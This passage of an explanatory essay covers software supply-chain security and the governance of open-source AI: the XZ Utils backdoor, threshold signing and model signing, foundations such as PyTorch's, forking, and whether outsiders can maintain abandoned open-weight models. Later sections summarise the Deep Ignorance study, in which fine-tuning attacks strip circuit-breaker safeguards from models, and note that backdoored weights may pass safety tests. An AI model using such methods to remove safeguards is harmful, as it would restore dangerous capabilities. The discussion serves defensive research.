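The attack depended on Collin adding a maintainer, but that doesn't mean he should have carried on alone, because his isolation made him vulnerable to the pressure. The main failure was that Jia Tan received nearly complete authority, with almost nobody to check how it was used. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* proposes review by several people and tests of how software behaves while it is built. These measures would have made the attack harder, but the paper's claim that they would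 end dependence on a single maintainer is untested.

An ordinary second review might well have failed. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) found only eight malicious commits among a large amount of normal maintenance. The natural reviewer was Collin, who already had too little time. He is listed as accepting a February 2024 change in which a tiny typo disabled a security feature, although Jia Tan may have forged his name. It would have been better for someone else to build the package independently and explain every difference from the published one.

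Collin had kept some authority to himself, and this helped the project recover. In a statement on Tukaani, the project's website, he said that only he had access to the main site and its own code repositories. Jia Tan had access only to what was on GitHub, so Collin could cut off the web page and move the project back to its old address. He also confirmed that Jia Tan had signed the backdoored packages, so anyone who checked would have found a valid signature from a genuine maintainer. Debian has since spread the work on its own copy, and its *News for package xz-utils* shows four people behind the uploads in 2026.

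### Signing with several keys

A digital signature shows that the holder of a secret key approved a file and that nobody has changed the file since. With threshold signing, a release counts as official only if a minimum number of keyholders have signed it, such as three out of five. The Update Framework, an open specification for secure software updates, combines this with a division of labour between four roles:

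- Root keyholders sign the list of keys that users should trust for every role, and the number of signatures each role needs.
- Targets keyholders sign a list of the official files, with each file's size and hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file does).
- The snapshot key signs a record of which lists belong together, so that an attacker can't combine old and new ones.
- The timestamp key signs a frequent notice of the latest snapshot. This key has to stay online because the process is automatic, but a thief could do little with it alone. The other keys should stay offline.

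Suppose a project requires three of five signatures for its targets list. An update then goes as follows:

1. The user's software starts with a trusted root file that came with it.
2. It fetches any newer root files in order and checks the signatures on each.
3. It fetches the timestamp and rejects it if it has expired or is older than the last one.
4. It checks that the snapshot matches the timestamp and that no version number has gone backwards.
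5. It accepts the targets list only if three different keys have signed it.
6. It downloads the file and compares its hash with the one on the list.

When a keyholder leaves, the root keyholders sign a new root file without that person's key. If they are changing the root keys themselves, enough holders of the old keys and enough holders of the new keys must sign. For example, if the old file required two signatures and the new one requires three, the change needs signatures from two old keys and three new ones, so one stolen key isn't enough to replace the others.

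Expiry dates protect users from an attacker who blocks new versions and keeps serving an old one, because the software detects that its information is out of date. But keyholders must keep renewing the signed lists. If too few remain to do this, updates stop, and the last willing maintainer can't publish even a legitimate fix. If the project has lost too many root keys, it also can't appoint replacements through the normal process and must get a new root file to users some other way.

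The right threshold depends on which danger is greater. Suppose each keyholder has a 5% chance each year of being unavailable when the project needs a release, and a 1% chance of having their key stolen or misused. If these events are independent, the risks are:

| Signatures needed | Project can't publish | Attacker can publish |
|---|---|---|
| The only holder | 5% | 1% |
| Any one of five | 0.00003% | 4.9% |
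| Any two of five | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.001% |
| All five | 22.6% | almost 0% |

With a threshold of three, the project can't publish if at least three of the five are unavailable. There are ten groups of three and five of four, so the probability is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵, or about 0.12%. The same calculation with 1% in place of 5% gives the attacker's chance.

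Giving five people full rights to publish almost removes the risk that nobody is available to do it, but makes an attack nearly five times as likely. Roughly the same thing happened on a smaller scale when XZ Utils went from one maintainer to two. Requiring all five people to sign each release makes an attack less likely, but one absence can then block a release. Requiring any three of the five to sign is much safer than relying on one person, against both absence and attack.

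These figures depend heavily on the five keyholders being independent of each other. If all five work for one company, and there is a 2% yearly chance that it closes the project or dismisses the team, the risk of being unable to publish rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%. That is still better than 5%, but a much smaller improvement. If there is also a 0.5% chance that an intruder in the company's systems gets all five keys, an attack becomes about 500 times as likely as in the table.

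Python's limit of two steering council members per employer would work well for keyholders when three of five must sign a release. An employer with two keyholders can't publish anything alone, and if it withdraws both, the other three can still sign. The keyholders also have to judge each release independently. If four of them sign whatever the fifth sends, the scheme protects against stolen keys but not against a malicious maintainer who has gained the project's trust, as Jia Tan did at XZ Utils.

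### What a signature on a model proves

Some AI developers now sign their models. The main standard, OpenSSF Model Signing, comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. The developer computes a hash of each file in the model's folder and signs a list of the hashes. Anyone who downloads the model can recompute the hashes and check whether they match the signed list. Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*.

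A valid signature lets users verify where a model came from and that nobody has altered it since it was signed, but not that the model is safe. Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) acknowledges that signing does not in itself guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness. The developer or an outside tester can attach further signed statements, such as a test score. The signature on such a statement proves only who made it, not that it is true, but users can then hold the signer responsible if it is false.

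The same document also claims that signing eliminates the risk of a malicious or hacked hub altering a model. This is true only if users check the signatures. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that developers have begun to sign models, but checking the signature when a server downloads a model is still a manual step.

No well-known developer appears to require signatures from several independent parties before it releases a model. IBM calls signing for its Granite models experimental and instructs users to check for one IBM email address. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* likewise describes a check to confirm that NVIDIA published the file. Either company may require several people to approve a release internally, but users can't tell from the signature.

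A developer could use a three-of-five rule for model releases, since The Update Framework works with any kind of file. It is harder to decide what the additional signers would check. With software, they can rebuild the program and compare the results. More than 96% of the packages in one recent Debian version came out identical when Debian's automated tests built them twice under different conditions. Almost nobody outside the developer could rebuild a large model and compare the results, and its weights are as unreadable as the test files in XZ Utils. Outside signers could run their own safety tests and refuse to sign if the model failed, although a well-hidden backdoor might pass.

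Inside the company, different teams could sign at different stages. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing the model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with it in between. Signing twice would not catch someone who had corrupted the training itself.

Independent checking is much more realistic for compressed copies, which many people run instead of the original. The original developer's signature doesn't cover these copies, because compression changes the files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded collections in GGUF, the format llama.cpp uses. None recorded all the information needed to recreate its files exactly, partly because the format has no place to record the software environment used to make the copy.

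The problem looks fixable. Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the 4-bit files they tried from four collections using only the published details. Once they supplied two missing settings, seven of eight target files matched exactly on a common type of processor. If publishers recorded those settings, a second party could repeat the compression and add its own signature to confirm the result. This check would expose tampering by a repackager, but it would miss any backdoor already in the original weights, because repeating the compression would reproduce it.

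Outside keyholders could also continue to approve some official releases if a developer closed. For instance, if Moonshot AI had shared its keys with outsiders before closing, they could still approve a corrected chat template or a fine-tuned version of Kimi K3 as official. They would also need either control of the model's page or users whose software recognised their keys. They would not be able to train the model's successor.

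## Moving a project out of one company's hands

Between April 2020 and September 2023, 1,402 Meta employees contributed to PyTorch, the software library that most AI researchers use to build and train models. Meta's management could have stopped the project, though no single resignation could have. In 2014, by contrast, no company controlled OpenSSL, a library that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, but only one person worked on it full time.

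Co-maintainers and shared keys help when a project depends on too few people, as OpenSSL did. A project that depends on one organisation has to move something out of that organisation, such as its name, its budget or the final say over its future. The new owner is often a foundation, a non-profit that holds these things on behalf of several companies or a community. A foundation doesn't necessarily pay the project's developers, but companies can pool money in a fund that pays them without owning the project.

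### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

On 7 April 2014, OpenSSL's developers disclosed Heartbleed, a fault in a feature that checks whether an idle connection still works. One computer sends a short message, states its length and asks the other to send it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length against the message's actual length. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever else was in that part of the server's memory, which might include passwords or secret keys. The internet research company Netcraft estimated that about half a million websites were vulnerable.

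A doctoral student wrote the feature. Stephen Henson, one of OpenSSL's main developers, missed the mistake when he reviewed the code, and he added the feature at the end of 2011. Henson was the project's only full-time developer and had several hundred thousand lines of code to look after.

Steve Marquess, who managed the OpenSSL Software Foundation's finances, wrote a few days after the Heartbleed disclosure that the foundation typically received about $2,000 a year in donations. It earned the rest of its income from contracts, so its developers spent much of their time on what paying customers wanted. Marquess thought the project needed at least half a dozen full-time people.

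Within weeks, the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts Linux and many other open-source projects, set up the Core Infrastructure Initiative with Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook and others. They pledged about $3.9 million over three years for neglected software they all used, and the fund paid two developers to work on OpenSSL full time. That summer the OpenSSL project published a list of its own failings, including a backlog of bug reports, too little code review and no release plan. It then made code review compulsory, wrote a security policy and announced how long it would support each version.

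Two salaries made a real difference because OpenSSL already had people who understood the code and had the authority to publish it, but they did not have enough time to work on it. The companies did not need to take over the project, and none did.

### Maintenance funding since then

The Open Source Security Foundation replaced the Core Infrastructure Initiative in 2020. Companies pledged another $30 million in 2022 after a severe flaw was found in Log4j, a Java library that volunteers maintained. Germany set up the Sovereign Tech Fund the same year to pay for work on software that the public and businesses rely on.

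Such funds can only help projects that somebody has noticed. Lasse Collin was still maintaining XZ Utils unpaid in 2024, ten years after Heartbleed. A fund can also create a new dependence if most of its money comes from one donor.

AI has increased the amount of work that needs paying for, because maintainers have to read AI-generated security reports to tell the useful ones from the worthless ones. In January 2026, OpenSSL fixed 12 security flaws in one release, all of them found by an AI system from the security company AISLE. Some had been in the code since the 1990s. In five cases OpenSSL adopted a fix that the system had proposed, which must have saved its developers some time. That same month, the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because people were sending in so many worthless AI-written reports.

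Funders have mostly paid for finding flaws. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos, a model that is very good at finding them, through Project Glasswing. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. Maintainers can use the credits to find and fix flaws, but not to cover their living expenses.

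### PyTorch leaves Meta

PyTorch had been open source for years, but Meta alone decided its direction, and Meta employees had made more than 70% of all commits. In September 2022, Meta handed the project to a new PyTorch Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. The Linux Foundation (2022) listed AMD, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia as founding members with seats on the board, and argued that software of this importance benefits from "a neutral home".

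Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, used PyTorch's 2022 handover to measure the effect of neutral ownership. They distinguish access rights, which let people use and modify a technology, from control rights, which let someone decide its future. An open-source licence gives everyone access rights but may leave one company with all the control rights. Companies often loosen both together, which makes it hard to tell which one matters. PyTorch's licence stayed the same, so the handover changed only control.

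Even control changed less than the announcement suggested. The board deals with business questions, and the existing maintainers still lead the technical work. As late as July 2024, almost two years after the handover, only Meta employees could complete the last step of adding a change to the official repository, because Meta runs its own systems on the newest PyTorch code.

Yue and Nagle collected the commits that 4,138 people made to PyTorch's repositories between April 2020 and September 2023. They identified employers from email addresses and GitHub profiles, and checked the most active contributors by hand. Of these people, 1,402 worked at Meta, 265 for chip makers, and 304 for other companies, such as cloud providers and app developers. Most of the rest had no known employer, and many of those made only one change.

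A plain comparison of PyTorch before and after the handover would be misleading, because OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later and interest in AI soared. The study therefore uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. In slightly simplified form, its equation is:

Y = β₁ × (Group × Transition) + β₂ × (Group × After) + γ + δ + ε

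- Y is 1 if a person made any commit in a given month and 0 otherwise. A second version uses the logarithm of the number of commits.
- Group is 1 for the people of interest, such as chip makers' employees, and 0 for the comparison group.
- Transition is 1 from April to September 2022, when some companies already knew of the plan privately, and After is 1 from October 2022.
- γ is each contributor's usual level of activity, δ is whatever affected everyone in that month, and ε is the unexplained remainder.

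β₂ is therefore the extra change in the group after the handover, beyond the change in the comparison group.

The first comparison is between employees of all outside companies and people with no known company. The employees' chance of contributing in a given month rose from 11.2% to 15.0%. Yue and Nagle call this a 25.7% increase because they divide by the later figure. Dividing by the earlier figure, as is usual, gives about 35%. The gap between the two groups is statistically significant only for the transition period, so this comparison is weak evidence of a lasting increase.

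Separating chip makers from other companies gives a much clearer result. Yue and Nagle also added TensorFlow, Google's rival to PyTorch, which had no change of ownership. They left out Meta's employees on PyTorch and Google's on TensorFlow. Their estimates imply these average chances of contributing in a given month:

| Contributors | Before April 2022 | From October 2022 | Change in percentage points |
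|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers, PyTorch | 10.2% | 19.9% | +9.7 |
| Other companies, PyTorch | 12.3% | 10.4% | −1.9 |
| Chip makers, TensorFlow | 17.8% | 14.3% | −3.5 |
| Other companies, TensorFlow | 9.5% | 4.2% | −5.3 |

Chip makers gained 11.6 points relative to other companies on PyTorch, but only 1.8 on TensorFlow. The difference of 9.8 points, which is the study's triple-difference estimate, is statistically significant. If excitement over ChatGPT had simply made chip makers keener to work on AI software, they should have gained about as much on TensorFlow. The study's text gives their increase on PyTorch as 47%, again using an unusual calculation, but the table shows that their chance of contributing nearly doubled.

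Much of the new work was probably outside the core of PyTorch. Nearly all of Google's commits, for example, went to a separate repository that makes PyTorch run on Google's own chips. That work helps people who rent those chips, but it doesn't replace a Meta engineer who maintained the core. The Linux Foundation took technical control of only the main repository, and when Yue and Nagle looked at that repository alone, the estimate fell to 6.3 points and was only marginally significant. They describe this result as equivalent, which overstates the similarity.

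Meta's participation in PyTorch rose during the transition and then dropped sharply. Many of its established contributors made their last commit just before the announcement. Meta's decline relative to contributors with no known company is not statistically significant in the main analysis, but it becomes significant if the data start even one month later. It is also unclear whether the loss of control caused the decline, because Meta chose when to hand PyTorch over and announced 11,000 layoffs in November 2022.

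Overall, the project gained very little. Yue and Nagle also divided the code into 158 parts and found that outside companies tended to do less in the parts where Meta did less, so they were not filling the gaps Meta left. Nagle's laboratory receives money from the Linux Foundation, but the foundation would have hoped for a better result.

### Why the chip makers came

Yue and Nagle explain the result with an economic idea called hold-up. Suppose a chip maker spends two years writing code that makes PyTorch run fast on its processors. The code has no other use, so the investment is lost if Meta drops support for those processors. No contract can cover every such decision in advance, so a cautious chip maker will invest less from the start. A board of several companies makes the investment safer because Meta can no longer make these decisions alone.

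A company that uses PyTorch to build an app is less exposed to hold-up than a chip maker. It relies on commands that all users share, which are unlikely to change much, and the licence lets it keep the version it has. A neutral owner should therefore attract chip makers more than app developers, as happened with PyTorch.

A seat on the board doesn't seem to explain the increase. Microsoft and Amazon were founding members but did not contribute more afterwards. Chip makers without a seat on the first board increased their contributions the most. Nvidia had a seat but contributed less. Yue and Nagle suggest that Nvidia's chips were already so popular that it had little to fear from Meta, and that sharing power with its competitors reduced its influence. They acknowledge that this is speculation.

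By the same reasoning, the original sponsor has less incentive to pay once it has given up control. Before a project moves to a foundation, its maintainers should ask how much of the work the sponsor does and which outsiders have an investment to protect. PyTorch had several rich chip makers. A small safety library used by thousands of developers but central to no company's product may have no comparable backers. If its sponsor loses interest, a neutral owner won't be much help without a fund like the one that paid OpenSSL's developers.

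### llama.cpp joins a company

llama.cpp has moved in the opposite direction, from one person's project to a company's. Georgi Gerganov released it in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's Llama model on a MacBook. Willison (2026), in *ggml.ai joins Hugging Face to ensure the long-term progress of Local AI*, quotes the original description, in which Gerganov called the program "hacked in an evening" and admitted to having no idea whether it worked correctly. Meta's own software for the model had required Nvidia hardware.

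Gerganov's team joined Hugging Face on 20 February 2026. One of its members wrote in *GGML and llama.cpp join Hugging Face* (2026) that the company would handle legal, financial, hiring and marketing work, and hoped the project could recruit more developers. SitePoint's *ggml joins hugging face* notes that the licences stayed the same but Hugging Face gained direct influence over the project's plans. In Yue and Nagle's terms, everyone kept their access rights while some control passed to Hugging Face.

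Willison welcomed the move because Hugging Face had been a good steward of Transformers, the library that most new models rely on. The first results support that view. On 13 November the team published version 1.0.0 of llama.cpp. According to EconoTimes' *Hugging Face team releases llama.cpp with firmer version rules* (2026), the team promised to change the main version number whenever an update would break other people's programs, and was adding machines to test changes on all the major kinds of hardware. An unpaid developer working alone would struggle to offer either. Gerganov is still involved and is listed as a co-author of the announcement, *llama.cpp v1.0.0* (Bevenius, 2026).

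In September, however, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face. If the purchase goes through, Nvidia will own llama.cpp, a leading program for running models without Nvidia's chips. Huang (2026), in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, promises that developers will not need Nvidia hardware to use the platform and that it will continue to support other companies' chips. The llama.cpp team has likewise promised to remain independent of any particular hardware and to keep supporting all the types it supports now. It added that Nvidia's engineers had been contributing code for more than a year.

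These assurances deserve some weight, since Nvidia's help began well before the deal and in November EconoTimes still listed AMD, Intel, Qualcomm, Arm and IBM among the companies providing hardware support. But the hold-up problem concerns what an owner may do later. AMD could reasonably invest less in llama.cpp even if it only suspected that a future Nvidia manager would neglect code for AMD's chips.

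In *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, written on taking charge of the PyTorch Foundation, Collier (2026) warns that choice can narrow "even without intent" when documentation, attention and performance work favour one kind of hardware. With llama.cpp, an early sign of such neglect would be fixes for AMD or Intel chips waiting longer for review than fixes for Nvidia's.

Hugging Face's money and staff have made llama.cpp less dependent on Gerganov, but probably more dependent on whoever owns Hugging Face. vLLM, the other inference program discussed earlier, now belongs to the PyTorch Foundation. llama.cpp could also move there while Hugging Face kept paying its developers. That would protect the project's name and publishing accounts from a change of policy at Nvidia, though PyTorch's experience suggests that the payments might shrink.

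### Stewards under the EU Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, gives organisations that look after open-source software their own legal status, "open-source software steward", with lighter obligations than manufacturers have. Manufacturers are responsible for the security of the digital products they put on the market and must deal with vulnerabilities for a support period that is normally at least five years. Foundations had protested that early drafts of the Act could have treated them as manufacturers of software they give away.

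A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose includes sustained support for developing specific open-source software intended for commercial use, and which ensures that the software remains viable. Many foundations qualify, and a company can be a steward of software it supports but doesn't sell. An individual can't be a steward, so the Act would have placed no obligations on Collin.

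Stewards must have a documented cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and proper handling of vulnerabilities, and must cooperate with the authorities. To the extent that they take part in development, they must also report any vulnerability that attackers are exploiting, with a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notice within 72. They must also report serious security incidents on the systems they provide for development. Authorities cannot fine stewards for breaking these rules. Manufacturers' reporting duties began on 11 September 2026, but the article on stewards, like most of the Act, applies from 11 December 2027.

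None of this requires a steward to keep a second maintainer, name a successor or pay anyone. Some of the duties on manufacturers may be more useful to a small project. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in an open-source component must report it to whoever maintains the component and share any fix it has written, so companies will no longer be able to repair only their own copy.

The PyTorch Foundation's software fits the steward category well. Hugging Face's position with llama.cpp is less clear, because a company that makes money from a program may count as its manufacturer. Open-weight models fit the category badly. The Act defines open-source software as software with openly shared source code and a licence that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it. Moonshot AI has not published the full training code for Kimi K3, and the model's licence restricts some large businesses.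 Weights alone may not even be software under the Act, which defines software as computer code.

### Could a foundation own a model family?

Collier lists PyTorch, vLLM, DeepSpeed and Ray among the projects the PyTorch Foundation now looks after. All four are software, but a foundation could also be the legal owner of a family of models. The developer would transfer the name, the model hub account, the signing keys and whatever rights it has in the weights. Like outside keyholders, the foundation could then keep issuing small corrections if the developer went bankrupt or lost interest.

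The main difficulty for a foundation that takes over a model is producing the next version. Software improves through thousands of small changes, which a foundation can accept from anyone. A new generation of a model usually requires an expensive training run, and nobody can contribute a small piece of one by proposing a change to the weights. DeepSeek's V3 model became famous for being cheap when it came out in December 2024, yet the company estimated that its main training run cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research and experiments. By comparison, the Core Infrastructure Initiative began with $3.9 million for many projects over three years.

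Some non-profit and public bodies, such as Ai2 and the Swiss consortium, train models, so a model family needn't belong to a company. But these bodies rely on large donors or on access to particular machines, so a family that moved to one of them from a company would still depend on a single organisation, though perhaps one with more reason to keep its models open.

A foundation with many corporate members would spread that risk if they were willing to pay. Yue and Nagle's study gives some reason to doubt that they would be. The companies that contributed more to PyTorch after the handover needed it to support their chips. A chip maker that wants a model to run well on its hardware can usually do this by improving vLLM or llama.cpp, without any say in how the model is trained. Cloud providers and app developers did not increase their contributions to PyTorch, and they can already keep any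 model weights they have downloaded. The original developer would also have less reason to pay for training runs once it shared control of the resulting model.

Companies that build on a model family do have one interest to protect, the supply of new versions. Those that had built on Llama found this out in April 2026, when Meta released its next major model, Muse Spark, without downloadable weights. A bank or government that has spent years adapting its systems to one family might pay to secure a successor. This dependence is also a hold-up problem, which a foundation could reduce.

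Members would have to commit computing time as well as money several years ahead, and enough of both for a training run to continue if one member withdrew. The foundation would also need the training data, the code and its own engineers with direct access to the computers, which BigScience's volunteers did not have. If one member supplied most of the machines and the people who could run them, that member would still decide whether there was a next version, regardless of the foundation's voting rules.

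## Forking: why weights can be copied but rarely rebuilt

A foundation can take over a project only if the owner agrees, but every open-source licence lets anyone copy a project and continue it independently without the original maintainers' consent. This is called forking. The FindBugs developers who spent a year trying to reach their leader eventually forked the code under a new name, SpotBugs, and have published many new versions since.

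A fork doesn't get the old project's name or publishing accounts, so its maintainers have to set up their own and persuade users to switch. If the original is still active, they also need enough developers to keep up with it.

### Valkey and Redis

Redis is database software that holds data in a computer's memory for speed. In March 2024, the company that owns it replaced its open-source licence with terms that restrict selling Redis as an online service. It complained that cloud companies profited from such software without reinvesting in it. Eight days after the licence change, the Linux Foundation announced a fork, Valkey, backed by companies including Amazon, Google and Oracle. The analyst firm RedMonk found no obvious precedent for such large companies organising a fork so quickly. It added that most forks fail because too few people join early on.

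Valkey did not have that problem. Lorusso (2025), in *Forking Ahead*, reported 1,000 commits, 150 contributors and 13 releases in the first year, with nearly 50 companies taking part. The Linux Foundation, which hosts Valkey, published those figures, but later outside evidence also shows an active project. RedMonk's *Two Years of Valkey* (2026) compared the two projects' commit histories and found Valkey slightly ahead of Redis in all but two months of 2025. Forks usually decline soon after they start, but Valkey showed no sign of this. It also draws on a wider range of organisations than Redis, although Amazon's 30 contributors far outnumber those from any other company. Amazon and Google are RedMonk's customers, but the commits are public, so anyone can count them.

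Valkey, the fork of Redis, started with people who already knew the code. Percona's *Community Erosion Post License Change* looked at the 24 people who had contributed to Redis in the four months before the split and found that nine stopped contributing afterwards. Percona supports Valkey, and nine people is a small number, but they were more than a third of Redis's active contributors.

Forking may also influence maintainers who stay. Nyman, Mikkonen and colleagues argue in *Perspectives on Code Forking and Sustainability in Open Source Software* (2012) that the option to fork protects a community against despotic decisions, because a leader who ignores everyone else may end up leading nobody. Redis partly fits this argument. The threat of a fork did not stop the company from changing its licence, but a little over a year later it went back to an open-source one, and the project's original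 author returned too. The chief executive wrote on the Redis website that the change had "hurt our relationship with the Redis community" but had achieved its goal, since Amazon and Google now maintained their own version. The company could therefore tolerate the fork, so its return to an open-source licence is only moderate evidence that forks restrain leaders.

### Copying, modifying and rebuilding

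People who fork a program can copy, modify and rebuild it. Programmers seldom distinguish these abilities because source code provides all three. People who fork an open-weight model can only copy and modify it.

Copying a model takes a download and enough storage, and the copy works without the original. *Something is afoot in the land of Qwen* (Willison, 2026) lists one small model in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family at 4.57 gigabytes and the largest at 807 gigabytes.

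Programmers modify a copy of software by editing its code, while someone who has downloaded a model can modify their copy by fine-tuning it, merging it with another model or compressing it.

Rebuilding software or a model means producing it again from its source materials, with changes made before or during production. A programmer rebuilds software by compiling the edited source code, often within minutes. Rebuilding a model requires training it again from its data and training code.

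| | Open-source program | Open-weight model | Model with published data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | Anyone | Anyone with enough storage | Anyone with enough storage |
| Modify | Anyone who can program | Anyone with suitable chips and some skill | Anyone with suitable chips and some skill |
| Rebuild | Usually anyone with a computer | Usually only the developer | Anyone who can afford and manage the training run |

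*The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot* (Kelkar, 2026) discusses a proposal by the machine-learning researcher Ben Recht for an open research community outside the big AI companies. Recht thinks it would need people, data and access to enough chips. Valkey mainly needed people, because the code was already public and contributors could build and test it on machines they had.

### Why outsiders can't fully take over

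Someone who can modify a model but not rebuild it can still do a lot of useful maintenance. The argument that this falls short of a full takeover has four premises:

1. To maintain something fully, people need it in the form in which changes are best made.
2. For some faults in a model, that form is the training data and process, not the finished weights.
3. Developers usually keep the data and much of the process private.
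4. The training run costs more than most outsiders can pay.

If all four are true, most outsiders can't fully take over a model that its developer has abandoned. Secrecy and cost are separate obstacles, and either is enough to stop most people. Publishing all the data would remove only the secrecy. The argument would be weakened more if retraining were rarely necessary.

The idea that one form of a work is best for making changes comes from software licensing. The GNU General Public License, which covers the Linux kernel, defines source code as "the preferred form of the work for making modifications to it". An expert can sometimes fix a single fault without the source code, but this is a poor way to maintain a program for years. In November 2017, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Equation Editor, an old part of Office. Security researchers who compared the old and new files concluded that Microsoft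 had edited the compiled program directly instead of rebuilding it from source code. Researchers soon reported more flaws, and in January 2018 Microsoft removed Equation Editor.

Fine-tuning is much more practical than editing a compiled program by hand. The person doing it can supply examples of better output without knowing which weights cause a fault. Whether outsiders can take over a model therefore depends partly on how many faults fine-tuning can fix.

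### What fine-tuning can fix

Many faults can be fixed without retraining a model from scratch. Fixing the Kimi K3 chat template required no change to the weights. If a model answers in the wrong format, is too wordy or performs badly on a company's legal documents, further training on a few thousand good examples may be enough. Developers also use further training for some of their own updates, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

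Most of the faults users notice are plausibly of this kind, but nobody appears to have counted them. Cases are harder when a model contains information it shouldn't and somebody wants that information removed.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether removing text from the training data gives more lasting protection than suppressing the knowledge afterwards. They studied knowledge related to biological weapons, using published questions as a stand-in for the truly dangerous material. They trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They used the unfiltered data for one model. For others, a program first searched every document for listed terms such as "pathogen".

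The strictest filter removed every document containing at least two of the listed terms, about 8% of the main training data. A more careful version passed the suspicious documents from the last stage of training to a small classifier, which restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

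They compared these models with copies of the unfiltered model that they had treated after training. The main treatment, circuit breaking, trains a model so that dangerous topics scramble its internal processing. Before anyone tampered with the models, the two approaches worked about equally well. Circuit breaking did slightly better on multiple-choice questions, and filtering did slightly better when the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others.

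The researchers tried to undo the protection by fine-tuning the models on up to 305 million tokens of biology papers, over as many as 10,000 steps. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models still resisted, and by the researchers' measure they withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the models given safeguards after their initial training.

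The researchers also ran a test without an attacker, which is even more relevant to ordinary maintenance. They fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological weapons. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores didn't change. An outsider could therefore add a safeguard like circuit breaking to an abandoned model, and the next person could accidentally destroy it while adapting the model to write product descriptions.

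*Deep Ignorance* quotes a possible explanation from Jain and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying abilities and usually adds a thin "wrapper" on top of them. A little more fine-tuning can then restore what the wrapper hid. But if the model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it from the beginning.

Filtering has its own limits. When the researchers put a relevant passage in the prompt, the filtered models could use it to answer questions about dangerous topics. Adding circuit breaking helped with this, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a relevant passage. The models were also small and deliberately undertrained by commercial standards. The researchers expected that mixing false biology documents into the training data would strengthen the protection, but it gave no clear benefit, so even people who can rebuild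 a model may not know what to change.

The experiments support the premise that some faults are best fixed in the data, but only for faults like unwanted facts, which removing documents can keep out of a model. It isn't obvious which documents someone would remove to stop a model from flattering its users, and a bad habit like that may be easier to correct after training. The experiments also show that fine-tuning, though cheaper, can't do everything retraining can.

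Developers are already making this kind of change. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that Alibaba, like Moonshot before it, removed training data meant to make its model better at attacking computer systems. Alibaba kept the data on defending them.

### The cost of training again

Developers often measure training in chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one runs. DeepSeek reported 2.788 million chip-hours for its 2024 model V3, of which post-training accounted for only about 5,000. Meta reported 30.84 million for Llama 3.1 405B, released the same year.

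O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or 34 chip-hours. The cost of training one of their models from scratch can be estimated with a common rule of thumb, which is six calculations per weight per token:

6 × 6.9 billion × 550 billion ≈ 2.3 × 10²² calculations

An Nvidia H100 chip performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, so the job would take one chip about 57 million seconds, or 16,000 hours. The last column of the table shows how long each job would take on eight chips, roughly the number in one powerful server.

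| Job | Chip-hours | Time on eight chips |
|---|---|---|
| Training Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million | 440 years |
| Training DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | 40 years |
| Training a *Deep Ignorance* model (estimate) | 16,000 | 12 weeks |
| Post-training for DeepSeek-V3 | 5,000 | 26 days |
| Fine-tuning a *Deep Ignorance* model | 34 | 4 hours |

These times only give a sense of scale, because the chips were not all the same type and eight of them together don't have enough memory to train the two largest models. For both DeepSeek-V3 and the *Deep Ignorance* models, the full training took roughly 500 times as long as the later adjustment. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed, V3's post-training cost about $10,000 and the fine-tuning attack would cost about $70.

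These figures leave out failed runs, earlier experiments, salaries and the work of collecting data. They also make post-training look cheaper than it now is. If a developer spends heavily on post-training, as Moonshot did for K3.1 Pro, outsiders may be unable to repeat even the stage that starts from finished weights.

However, thousands of companies and most governments could afford DeepSeek's $5.6 million, the price of one successful run. It would be harder for them to assemble a team that could get the run right without paying for several failures first. Cost still prevents nearly all individuals and small organisations from rebuilding a model, and almost everybody from rebuilding the largest ones.

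### Models that publish everything

A few developers do publish their data and code. They include Ai2 with OLMo, EleutherAI with Pythia and the Swiss consortium with Apertus.

*Project Greenhouse* (Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues, 2026) defines a fully open model by describing training as a network. The points are datasets and sets of weights, and each link is a computation that turns some of them into others. For example, one link leads from a collection of web pages to a base model, and another leads from that base model and a set of worked examples to a finished model. A model is fully open if every point and link leading to it is public and none depends on anything proprietary. By this definition, a model fine-tuned from Qwen can't be fully open, even if the person who fine-tuned it publishes everything they did, because Qwen was trained on data that Alibaba has not released.

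Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the tracing has to stop somewhere, so they accept widely used public datasets as starting points and don't require a record of who wrote each web page. They don't settle how to treat training text generated by a proprietary model. If that text is public, anyone can train on it again, but they can't generate a new version if the company withdraws the model.

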